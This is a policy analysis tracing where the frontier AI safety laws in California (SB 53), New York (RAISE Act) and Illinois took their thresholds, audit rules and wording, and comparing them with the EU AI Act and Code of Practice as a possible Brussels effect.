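California's Office of Emergency Services runs an online portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report incidents. Its page on the law, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, explains what they can submit but doesn't give the number of reports received. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists can't obtain them through a records request.

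Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that analysed SB 53, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. The office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

The state has pursued the Hugging Face case by other means. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" when he sued OpenAI in November (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

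The first official figures on reported incidents could come in 2027. From 1 January that year, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary will be anonymized, but it may show how many incidents companies reported.

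## Who is covered, and who proposed the thresholds?

The legislative record documents the origins of SB 53's scope more explicitly than those of any other part of the law. Legislative staff named the AI Act as an inspiration for the bill's flexible scope and took its first revenue threshold from Anthropic, which they cited in a footnote. The compute threshold is also American. The part that can be linked to Europe is officials' power to change whom the law covers, most of which the Assembly removed before the bill passed.

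### Why the American threshold is ten times higher

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission, but it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. California and New York use a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so neither law covers a model just below it, however dangerous the model is.

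The 10^26 figure came from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which would have required developers of models above it to report their safety tests to the federal government. A few months later, Wiener put the same number in SB 1047, whose threshold Inside Global Tech said "mirrors" the one in the order. He used it again in SB 53. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the figure was familiar in California.

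The AI Act is very unlikely to be the source. EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, some weeks after Biden signed his order. By 2025 the people working on SB 53 knew the European figure, since the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that California's was "tenfold higher". They still kept the American figure. If either side borrowed the idea of a compute threshold, the dates suggest it was Europe, although researchers had discussed such thresholds before either government acted.

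The stated reason for the higher threshold, in the findings of the 8 July bill, was that it covered "only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". Training costs rise roughly in proportion to compute, so the European threshold can cover a company with about a tenth of that budget.

### What the AI Act contributed

In its July analysis, the committee quoted the California report's passage on Annex XIII. It then wrote that SB 53 "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report", and explained that all three emphasise flexibility in deciding whom a policy covers.

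The committee's staff wrote this credit, not the bill's drafters, so it is weaker evidence of borrowing than such a specific credit would normally be. In the same analysis, Wiener, in a statement, and the sponsors, in a letter, credit only the California report for the power to update the bill's scope.

Most of the updating mechanism comes from SB 1047, a closer source than the AI Act. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to issue its first regulations by 1 January 2027 and update them every year. The 8 July bill gave the Attorney General the same deadline and yearly cycle. Both bills also provided that, if no regulations were written in time, the original definition "shall be operative until the regulation is adopted". That phrase appears in SB 53 and in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a database copy of the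 earlier bill.

The criteria for choosing a new threshold came from the California report, which had advised lawmakers to consider how early a company can know that a rule applies to it, how hard the threshold is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the result. The 8 July bill required the Attorney General to consider nearly the same three things and used the report's term "external verifiability".

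SB 1047 would have let the state change the amount of compute, but not replace compute with a different test. The July version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General use a model's capabilities or a company's resources instead. This change is the one remaining feature that the AI Act could help explain. Europe's contribution was probably indirect, because the California report had recommended this kind of flexibility, with the AI Act as its main example.

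Even this power was narrower than the European one. The Attorney General could not have extended the law to companies that were poorly funded or far behind the frontier, even if their models posed a catastrophic risk. He could only have sent the Legislature a proposal, whereas the European Commission can itself designate a small company's model.

### From rulemaking to advice

The Assembly then took away the Attorney General's power to change the law's scope.

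| Law or bill | Who can change the scope | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Commission | The compute threshold, the other criteria, and the status of individual models |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, with approval from a new board | The amount of compute |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Attorney General | The definition of a large developer, within limits |
| SB 53, as signed | The Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Any definition, by passing a new law |

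The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had asked for something like this. In a July letter that the committee quoted, they welcomed the attempt to make the bill adaptable, but did not want the Attorney General to have "unfettered or unchecked authority" over whom it covered. They worried about letting an office without technical expertise decide, and suggested that a yearly review by a legislative committee might work better.

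The September version gave them much of what they wanted. The Department of Technology must now recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", starting by 1 January 2027. In September, the committee listed this among the changes that addressed opposition concerns. The committee also repeated its sentence about drawing inspiration from the AI Act, but no longer explained that the inspiration was flexibility.

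The final act also gives more weight to federal definitions than to European ones. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the department must follow a definition in federal law where that is consistent with the act's purposes, but it only has to consider thresholds in international standards.

The loss of the rulemaking power could matter a lot. The committee noted that companies may need less compute to build a dangerous model as training becomes more efficient. If that happens, the 10^26 threshold will exclude more of the models that worried the Legislature. The department can point this out every year, but changing the threshold will require a new law.

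### How Anthropic's figure became law

Under the 8 July bill, any company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations counted as a large developer, regardless of its revenue.

Anthropic had published a proposal for a transparency law a day earlier, which it said could work at the state, federal or international level. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed that the largest developers publish system cards and a "Secure Development Framework" describing how they assess and reduce severe risks, and certify that they were following the framework. Lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic compared the framework to its own Responsible Scaling Policy and to similar documents from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft.

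Anthropic wanted to exempt smaller companies but was tentative about where to draw the line. It said it had discussed two example thresholds internally: annual revenue of around $100 million, or around $1 billion a year in research and development or capital spending. It invited start-ups to comment and said lawmakers should review the thresholds periodically. Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) reported the $100 million figure the same day.

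Nine days later, Wiener agreed to add a $100 million revenue test to SB 53. The committee described it as a threshold "recently referenced by Anthropic" and cited the proposal in a footnote, which is very clear evidence of borrowing. The 8 July rewrite had no revenue test, and this suggests that it did not rely much on Anthropic's ideas about scope.

The committee took only half of the suggestion, leaving out the spending test. A laboratory that spent $2 billion before selling anything would have been covered under Anthropic's second example, but under SB 53 it isn't a large developer, however powerful its models are.

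By 5 September the figure had risen to $500 million. The committee listed the increase among the concessions to opponents, but didn't say who had proposed it or why they chose that number. The higher threshold mainly helped any frontier developer with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, which would no longer have to publish a safety framework. It made no difference to companies the size of Google or OpenAI.

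Two other changes made the law broader. The Assembly included affiliates' revenue in the test, so a large company can't avoid it by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. It also added the basic duties for smaller frontier developers. Under the July amendments, a company with revenue below $100 million would have had no duties.

Anthropic has since moved toward the thresholds already in law. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold matches the EU's and the revenue threshold matches California's, though Anthropic credits neither. It may have chosen them because lawmakers and companies already knew them.

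### The argument over small developers

The revenue test went against part of the California report. The report called generic thresholds based on a developer's size "generally undesirable" because they could miss small companies with powerful models, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and catch large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI.

The trade associations quoted this passage to the committee in September. They argued that SB 53 should focus on the risk a model poses rather than the size of its developer. In their view, the bill ignored small companies with dangerous models while imposing heavy costs on responsible large ones.

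SB 53 largely avoids the report's second problem because it applies its revenue threshold only to companies that have trained, or started training, a frontier model. A supermarket chain with billions in sales isn't covered just because it uses a chatbot.

The first problem is real, but DeepSeek is a poor example of it. The company trained V3, the model behind its R1 system, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), with 37 billion parameters active at a time. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below even the European threshold. Removing the revenue test would not have brought V3 under SB 53, so the example is an argument against relying on compute.

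The associations made that argument too. In July they called compute a "flawed proxy" for catastrophic risk and quoted the California report's advice to use it as a first filter at most. But they had an interest in the outcome, because they represented large companies that the bill would cover whether or not it exempted smaller ones. Their July letter warned the Legislature against "granting competitive advantages" to some companies over others.

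Supporters of the exemption replied that the burden should fall on the companies most likely to build dangerous models. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic said that smaller companies were less likely to do so and "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". This is a reasonable argument for exempting companies well behind the frontier, but a weaker one for exempting a company that has already trained a model above 10^26, since that takes a great deal of money whatever the company's sales are.

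The Legislature partly accepted the objection. It wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or companies behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be needed.

### Example: a mid-sized developer

Suppose a company has trained one model from scratch with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It has $200 million in annual revenue, no affiliates, and customers in Europe, California and New York.

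The model is three times over the EU threshold, so the company must notify the Commission and, unless it can show that the model is an exception, comply with Article 55. If it has signed the Code, it also writes a Safety and Security Framework and files a Model Report. These duties apply regardless of the company's revenue.

In California and New York, the company has none of the duties described here, because its model used less than a third of the compute in the states' definition. Its revenue doesn't matter there either. It would start to matter if the company's next model used 2 × 10^26 FLOP:

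| Rules | Current model (3 × 10^25) | Next model (2 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Article 55 duties, unless the model is an exception | Same |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not covered | Full duties if training cost more than $100 million |
| SB 53, after the July hearing | Not covered | Full duties, because revenue is over $100 million |
| SB 53, as signed | Not covered | Basic transparency report and incident reporting, but no framework |
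| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Not covered | No framework, because revenue is under $500 million |

The result under SB 1047 could have been different if the company had spent the 3 × 10^25 FLOP on fine-tuning (training an existing model further). The bill set a separate threshold for fine-tuning a covered model, at 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a cost of more than $10 million.

SB 53 has no such threshold. It counts fine-tuning toward the 10^26 total, but its definition of a frontier developer seems to require that the company itself used, or intends to use, that much compute. A company that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to make another developer's frontier model more capable would therefore probably not be covered.

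## How did New York end up with California's text?

New York copied from California twice. In June 2025, its legislature passed a RAISE Act that borrowed its structure and much of its wording from SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed. Six months later, Governor Hochul got legislators to replace most of that text with the wording of SB 53. The sponsors cited European rules when they campaigned for the bill, but there is little sign that those rules shaped it.

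### The bill that passed in June 2025

The text both houses passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered any "large developer", meaning one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. Before releasing a model, the developer had to write and implement a "safety and security protocol" describing its tests, cybersecurity and protections against "critical harm". That term meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

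The developer had to publish the protocol with redactions, but state officials could ask for a nearly complete copy. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

The bill's strictest provision banned the release of a model that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". SB 53 has no such ban. A company that broke New York's rules could have been fined up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

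Most of this came from SB 1047, which had the same name for the document, a similar ban, and the same combination of 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs. Both bills called for "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" and mentioned "sophisticated actors". The penalties were also similar, with the maximum tripling after the first violation. SB 1047 would have fined a developer up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. New York's first draft had 5% and 15%, and the June bill had $10 million and $30 million.

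New York did leave out some of SB 1047, including the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

### Did the June bill require audits?

The California Assembly committee that analysed SB 53 described New York's bill as requiring outside audits, and two law firms later made the same claim. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent audit among the act's duties. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* says the 2026 amendment removed an audit requirement and a section protecting employees.

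The June bill contains neither. Both were in the first version, from March 2025, which was also titled *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). Legislators removed them before the final vote. Cooley probably worked from the March text, because it also gives that version's definition of a large developer, which required at least one model costing more than $5 million to train.

The legislature had already given up the audits and the employee protections, so Hochul didn't bargain them away. She could have restored the employee protections by copying that part of SB 53 too, but the final law leaves it out. New York already has a general whistleblower law, which may be one reason.

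### How Hochul replaced the text

In early December 2025, Hochul sent legislators a draft that crossed out the entire RAISE Act. Lapowsky reported in Transformer (*New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*) that the new text came verbatim from SB 53, with minimal changes. A source quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) said the governor sent the draft on 9 December.

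The sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, had wanted a stronger law than California's. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reports that legislators understood the draft as a final offer and that a veto looked likely if they refused it.

The two sides reached a deal within ten days. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a requirement for more detailed frameworks, and a new state office. They lost the release ban and the threshold based on computing costs.

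Hochul signed the June bill unchanged on 19 December, with a memo recording the agreed changes. The legislature then passed the chapter amendment, bill S8828 on the New York State Senate's website, which repeals the June text and replaces it with a new article. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026.

The June bill was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it. The stricter law therefore seems to have been formally in effect for eight days before the amendment moved its effective date to 1 January 2027.

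### What New York copied from SB 53

| Subject | RAISE, June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | "safety and security protocol" | "frontier AI framework" | "frontier AI framework" |
| What it describes | "reasonable protections and procedures" | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "in detail", how the developer "handles" the same ten topics |
| Harm | "critical harm" to 100 or more people | "catastrophic risk" to more than 50 people | Same as SB 53 |
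| Weapons | "creation or use" of a weapon | "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one | Same as SB 53 |
| Deceptive models | No separate category | "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" | Same as SB 53 |
| Large developer | Over $100 million in computing costs | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Dangerous releases | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |

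Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, a table for the Future of Privacy Forum, marks the two laws' definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident as identical.

New York copied even from California's legislative findings, which create no duties. Both sets of findings state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, and that safety "will depend in part" on developers taking due care.

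New York's drafters also seem to have made a copying mistake. SB 53 puts the duty to report on internal use in its transparency section. New York moved that duty to its reporting section, 1422, but the clause that exempts these reports from public records requests still refers to the transparency section, 1421. Someone adapting California's text clause by clause could easily have made this mistake, but a drafter starting from scratch would have had little reason to cite the transparency section. A court would probably work out what the legislature meant.

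The sponsors' allies saw the rewrite as a weakening, and it did weaken the penalties and the release ban. But the California text also required transparency reports and regular summaries on internal use, which the June bill did not. It also cut the number of casualties needed for an event to count as a catastrophe by about half.

One of Lapowsky's sources complained that the rewrite "let China off the hook" by dropping a provision on knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one. The June bill counted the smaller model as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, and its supporters hoped this would cover the Chinese company DeepSeek. That was doubtful, because a company still had to spend more than $100 million in total on training frontier models to count as a large developer. At $5 million each, that would have taken about twenty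 distilled models.

The change from computing costs to revenue probably matters more. The June bill would have required a safety protocol from a company that spends heavily on training before it has much revenue, but the amended law, like SB 53, exempts such a company from the framework requirement.

### What New York kept or added

Gluck doubts that New York's change from "approaches" to "handles" makes much difference. She is probably right about the verb, but New York also added "in detail", which her quotation leaves out and which matters more. New York's attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish a "compliant document", so a vague framework carries some legal risk. Companies are likely to publish one framework for both states, so New York's wording could also give Californians more detailed frameworks.

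The new office inside the Department of Financial Services will publish a yearly report from 2028. Unlike the Californian agency that receives incident reports, it can also write rules to implement the law. It may consider rules requiring companies to send it their frameworks or provide more information after an incident.

To operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement listing its business names, addresses and contacts, and renew it every two years. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company has to list only owners of 50% or more, which few such companies have. The state can charge $1,000 for each day a statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information, and large developers share the cost of running the programme.

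Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million penalty, according to DWT. The sponsors got a much smaller penalty than they had wanted, but kept the threefold increase for repeat violations, which goes back to SB 1047.

New York also kept two provisions from its June bill that SB 53 lacks. One exempts academic research, and the other limits the law to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

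### Did any of this come from Europe?

The RAISE Act's sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, publicly compared their bill to the EU's rules in a statement on 21 August 2025, *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*. Critics had said the largest developers couldn't follow rules like those in the bill. The sponsors replied that dozens of developers had now signed the EU Code, and that this "makes clear that was always a lie".

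This is good evidence that they knew about the Code and thought it resembled their bill, but not that they borrowed from it, because the legislature passed the bill in June, before the final Code came out. Drafts of the Code were available earlier, but the June text is much closer to SB 1047 than to those drafts.

The December negotiations are a better test, because by then the sponsors could have asked for parts of the final Code. Here is how the provisions New York kept or added compare with it:

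| New York's provision | Nearest European rule | Closer source |
|---|---|---|
| Framework "in detail" | Code's list of framework contents | June bill's demand that companies "describe in detail" their tests |
| 72-hour incident reports | Code's deadlines of 2 to 15 days | SB 1047 |
| State office that can write rules | AI Office | Department of Financial Services |
| Ownership statements | None in the Code | Financial regulation |
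| Fees from developers | None in the Code | The department's usual funding |
| Higher repeat penalties | AI Act's fines based on turnover | SB 1047 and the June bill |
| Power to require frameworks | Code's rule that frameworks go to the AI Office | June bill, which sent protocols to two state agencies |
| Power to require more information after an incident | Code's follow-up reports | Cybersecurity rules |

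The last two provisions look the most like the EU Code, and New York's system would be noticeably closer to it if the new office used both powers. But the June bill had already involved state officials in reviewing protocols, and follow-up reports are common in cybersecurity regulation, which the department also handles. The sponsors don't seem to have asked for the Code's more distinctive requirements, such as independent testing of each new model.

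When Hochul signed the bill, everyone involved compared it to California's law. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors list how the bill goes further than SB 53. They also cite the International AI Safety Report and quote "another recent report", almost certainly the California report, which an earlier New York State Senate release links to. The statement doesn't mention the EU.

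The Carnegie Endowment (2026), whose president helped lead the California report, likewise wrote that New York had adopted SB 53's "trust but verify" approach.

The traceable influence on New York therefore comes from California. European ideas could have reached New York's final law through SB 53, but most of SB 53's provisions have closer American sources.

### Why New York wanted the same text

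AI companies and start-ups had urged New York to follow SB 53 more closely, Axios reported. Julie Samuels, head of the trade group Tech:NYC, argued that if the two states had similar laws, "we've just created a national standard". In its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy".

The companies had reason to prefer California's text because the largest developers already had to comply with SB 53, and an identical law in New York would add little to their compliance costs. Lapowsky wrote that copying SB 53 would be largely redundant, apart from giving New York's attorney general the power to punish violations. The original RAISE Act would have given companies new duties and restricted what they could release.

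They also lobbied hard. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Leading the Future, a political group funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, ran advertisements against Bores, who was running for Congress. The San Francisco Public Press reported that Leading the Future also donated to Hochul's re-election campaign, and that people who had lobbied to weaken California's law then turned to New York.

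One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the group had "scared her". Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no influence on government decisions, and Bores had himself raised $250,000 for Hochul at a fundraiser he held. The guess is weak evidence about her motives. Hochul's first draft went further than Tech:NYC had asked, since Tech:NYC had told lawmakers it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's.

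Hochul cited uniformity as the reason. In a statement quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), she said the law "builds on California's recently adopted framework" and creates a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states while the federal government lags behind.

The threat of federal action against state AI laws made this argument more attractive. On 11 December, two days after Hochul sent her draft, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge those laws. In it, he objected to "50 discordant" state standards. The order came too late to explain the draft, but Trump had said earlier that week that he would sign it, and Congress had already considered overriding state laws.

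Copying SB 53 gave New York little legal protection, because a federal law could override two identical state laws as easily as two different ones. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes both laws as potential "prime targets" for a federal challenge. But matching laws make it harder to argue that the states are creating a patchwork.

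In an interview with NPR (2025) on 14 December, Bores said that anyone worried about a patchwork of state laws should want Congress to pass a national standard. He contrasted California's "transparency standard" with New York's bill, which he called "the only pending real safety standard". Five days later, he and Gounardes accepted a law based mainly on California's.

*The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's analysis for the privacy association IAPP, calls New York's change a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect". The term, a play on the Brussels effect, refers to other states adopting California's rules. Political scientists have long used a similar term, the "California effect", for cases such as the spread of the state's strict car emission standards.

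That older term usually describes a strict rule that leads other places to strengthen theirs, but in New York, California's law mostly weakened a stricter bill. Companies that had opposed regulation in California now had a reason to support the same regulation in New York, because the alternative was the stricter bill.

### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois became the third state to adopt such a law with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. METR describes it as mostly similar to SB 53, with the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same target risks. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but companies don't have to publish frameworks or undergo audits until 2028.

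Illinois's law appears to have drawn on both earlier laws. Its whistleblower protections resemble California's, while its disclosure statements, shared fees and $1,000 daily penalty match New York's. It also bars the state's local governments from regulating frontier models.

The law's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party. This could look like a European import, because the Code requires companies to use external evaluators. But the details are much closer to the audit that New York's legislators dropped in 2025:

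| Feature | New York, March 2025 | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders check | Compliance with the law | Compliance with the law | Risks from the model |
| How often | Yearly | Yearly | For each new model, then at least every six months for the most capable ones, with exceptions |
| Start for newly covered companies | 90 days after qualifying | 90 days after qualifying | Tied to the model's release |
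| Contents of the report | Compliance, recommendations and internal controls | Compliance, recommendations and internal controls | Results of model evaluations |
| Signature | Lead auditor certifies the results | Lead auditor certifies the report | No equivalent |
| How long the company keeps the full report | While the model is deployed, plus five years | While the model is deployed, plus five years | No matching rule |

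The 90-day start and the lead auditor's signature are such arbitrary details that a common source is very likely. New York's audit provision came from SB 1047, which also required the signature and an assessment of internal controls. Illinois could have taken its version from New York's March text or from another American bill also based on SB 1047. The California report noted that Illinois legislators were already considering yearly audits in 2025.

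Some details of the Illinois audit are new. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, have no financial interest in the developer, and not accept payment that depends on their findings. These rules resemble those for financial auditors. The Code may have helped make outside scrutiny of AI companies seem normal, but the audit's design can be explained without it.

The Code's evaluators test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, while an Illinois auditor checks whether the company wrote a framework, followed it and published the required reports. A company could release a dangerous model and still pass the audit if its framework allowed the release.

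## Is this a Brussels effect?

This is only partly a Brussels effect. Anthropic and OpenAI each use one public document to meet California's law and other regulators' rules, and a European requirement on manipulation seems to have spread through those documents. There is much less evidence that American states copied EU law. OpenAI asked California to accept the EU Code in place of the state's own requirements, but no state appears to have agreed.

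### Bradford's theory

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the Brussels effect. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU can regulate much of the world economy without treaties or other governments' cooperation. Companies follow EU rules to sell in Europe, and often follow the same rules elsewhere because one version of a product is cheaper to run than two.

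That is the de facto form. In the de jure form, foreign governments adopt EU-style laws, sometimes because local companies ask them to. A company that already pays to meet EU rules loses little if its own government adopts similar ones, and its purely domestic competitors would then have to pay too.

Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gave five conditions for a jurisdiction to have this kind of power:

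1. It has a large consumer market that companies can't afford to leave.
2. Its regulators have the expertise and resources to turn that market into influence.
3. It chooses strict rules.
4. Its rules target something that can't easily move. Consumers mostly stay where they are, while capital can leave.
5. Companies find it costly or impractical to behave differently in different markets.

Bradford calls the fifth condition "non-divisibility" and says it is the most important one in the theory. Two global companies can't merge in America and stay separate in Europe, for example, so the stricter merger authority's decision applies everywhere. Some companies could use different practices in each market but choose not to, because they don't want to tell American customers that Europeans get better treatment.

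### What researchers predicted in 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, thought both forms of the effect were likely for parts of the AI Act. The Act was still a proposal then and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Anderljung later became one of the Code's vice-chairs.

They described a company's choice as a comparison of its profits outside the EU. It will sell the EU-compliant version everywhere if

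R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

Here R₁ is the revenue from selling the EU-compliant version outside Europe, and V₁ is the running cost of compliance. R₂ and V₂ are the corresponding amounts for a separate, non-compliant version. F is the fixed cost of making that separate version meet other countries' rules, and D is the cost of maintaining two versions. D is largest when the EU requires a change early in development, because everything built afterwards needs two versions.

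Companies sometimes, but not always, extend EU privacy protections to users in other countries. A study that Siegmann and Anderljung cite found that 58% of popular websites offered American users two of the main rights in the EU's GDPR, to erase their data and to move it elsewhere. But when WhatsApp changed its privacy terms in 2021, some of the most criticised parts applied only outside Europe.

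Siegmann and Anderljung were more doubtful that the United States would copy EU law. They found only a few past cases, and the best was REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. State reforms in California, Massachusetts and Maine cited EU law, particularly REACH, as did federal reform efforts such as the Kid-Safe Chemicals Act. American consumers also began asking for more information about chemicals.

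They found even less evidence that companies bound by EU rules persuade lawmakers elsewhere to adopt those rules. Their one clear example was an EU environmental management scheme, which its corporate members and the green movement worked together to spread. An international standard, ISO 14001, followed in 1996. The heads of Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft had called for an American privacy law like the GDPR, but it was hard to tell whether their companies lobbied for one.

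Siegmann and Anderljung expected that if the US adopted EU-style AI rules federally, a state, most notably California, would adopt them first. Companies would oppose the state law, but once they had to comply with it, they would ask Congress for a similar federal law.

This forecast is a reasonable starting point for judging SB 53. A state law on a new technology is one of the likelier places to find American borrowing from Europe, but such borrowing is still uncommon. The evidence of EU influence is also clearer for the chemicals reforms. Their supporters cited the EU law they admired, whereas the Assembly committee credited the AI Act only for SB 53's flexible scope.

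### Do frontier models meet the conditions?

The EU market is large enough for a Brussels effect. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the global AI market at 15% or more. The leading American developers other than Meta signed at least part of the Code.

The EU's regulatory capacity is less certain. The AI Office had outside experts to write the Code, but it gained its enforcement powers only after both states had finalized their laws. Until then, companies only had reason to prepare for European enforcement.

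The EU's threshold covers more models than California's. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26 as of May 2026. All of them were above the EU threshold, but only three were above California's. These are outside estimates, and companies often don't disclose the true figures.

The states are stricter on other points, including publishing frameworks and reporting deceptive models. The Brussels effect can't explain those requirements, since a jurisdiction can only export a rule that is stricter than the ones others already have. Europe also isn't always the stricter side in AI policy. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome.

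The fourth condition mostly holds, because European customers won't move to get a new model. A developer can delay a European release, as OpenAI has done with some products, but it loses sales while it waits.

Whether companies can limit a practice to Europe depends on the requirement. A developer that tests a model for a European release has also tested the model it sells in America, so it would save almost nothing by ignoring the results outside Europe. Security is also hard to limit to one region, because protecting the weights in one place is little use if thieves can copy them somewhere else.

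By contrast, a company can send a report to the AI Office in Brussels and publish nothing in America, at no extra cost. It can also apply some safeguards, such as a filter that runs on top of the model, only in Europe, although this could damage its reputation. The Brussels effect theory therefore predicts that European rules on testing and security will spread much further than European rules on reporting.

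The Code's voluntary status may not prevent a Brussels effect. The EU's code on online hate speech is also voluntary, and Siegmann and Anderljung note that Google, Facebook and other large companies applied it worldwide. They suggest that a few dominant companies can adopt a common standard together, so that none is at a disadvantage. The frontier AI industry is at least as concentrated as the industry that adopted the hate speech code.

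### One document for Europe and California

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that the company needs under the Code. OpenAI keeps its older Preparedness Framework as the basis for its internal practices, some of which go beyond the law.

Anthropic did something similar five months earlier, in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", without naming the Code. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that describes what the company considers best practice. It also said much of the new framework came from practices it had followed for years.

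A combined document by itself shows only that the requirements overlap. It would be stronger evidence of a Brussels effect if it included something that only Europe requires.

Both documents now do, because they cover harmful manipulation, which the Code includes and SB 53 does not.

| Company | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | No manipulation threshold in its safety policy | Added one in September 2025 |
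| OpenAI | Dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 | Included harmful manipulation in its May 2026 compliance framework |
| Anthropic | Did not list manipulation among the risks in its December 2025 compliance framework | Listed it by July 2026 |

Anthropic is the most useful case. At launch, it described the framework as covering cyber offence, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, it described the framework as also covering harmful manipulation, but the thresholds it listed for its voluntary policy still did not include manipulation. If Anthropic had just become more worried about manipulation, it would probably have changed the voluntary policy too. The Code is the most likely reason for the addition.

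OpenAI likewise presented its new framework as a response to "specific regulatory obligations". Neither company appears to limit its assessment of manipulation to European versions of its models. This is a small de facto Brussels effect.

It is harder to show that the Code changed what users outside Europe get. A company can add a risk to its framework, run tests and release the model it would have released anyway. No signatory appears to have said that it delayed or altered a model worldwide because of the Code. Companies would often keep such decisions confidential, so the lack of a public example is only modest evidence that no signatory did this.

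SB 53 could make these European additions matter more, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If OpenAI ignored its section on manipulation, California's Attorney General might argue that it had broken state law. OpenAI has a possible defence, since its document serves as the Californian framework for catastrophic risks "as defined under" the state law, and manipulation alone isn't one of them.

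### OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom

OpenAI made the most direct attempt to bring the Code into Californian law. On 11 August 2025, while the Assembly was still amending SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Lehane said that OpenAI had announced its intention to sign the Code, and that the Code's requirements were similar to many that California was considering.

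He asked the state to treat a developer as compliant with its own requirements if the developer did either of two things:

- signed a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the Code
- made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models

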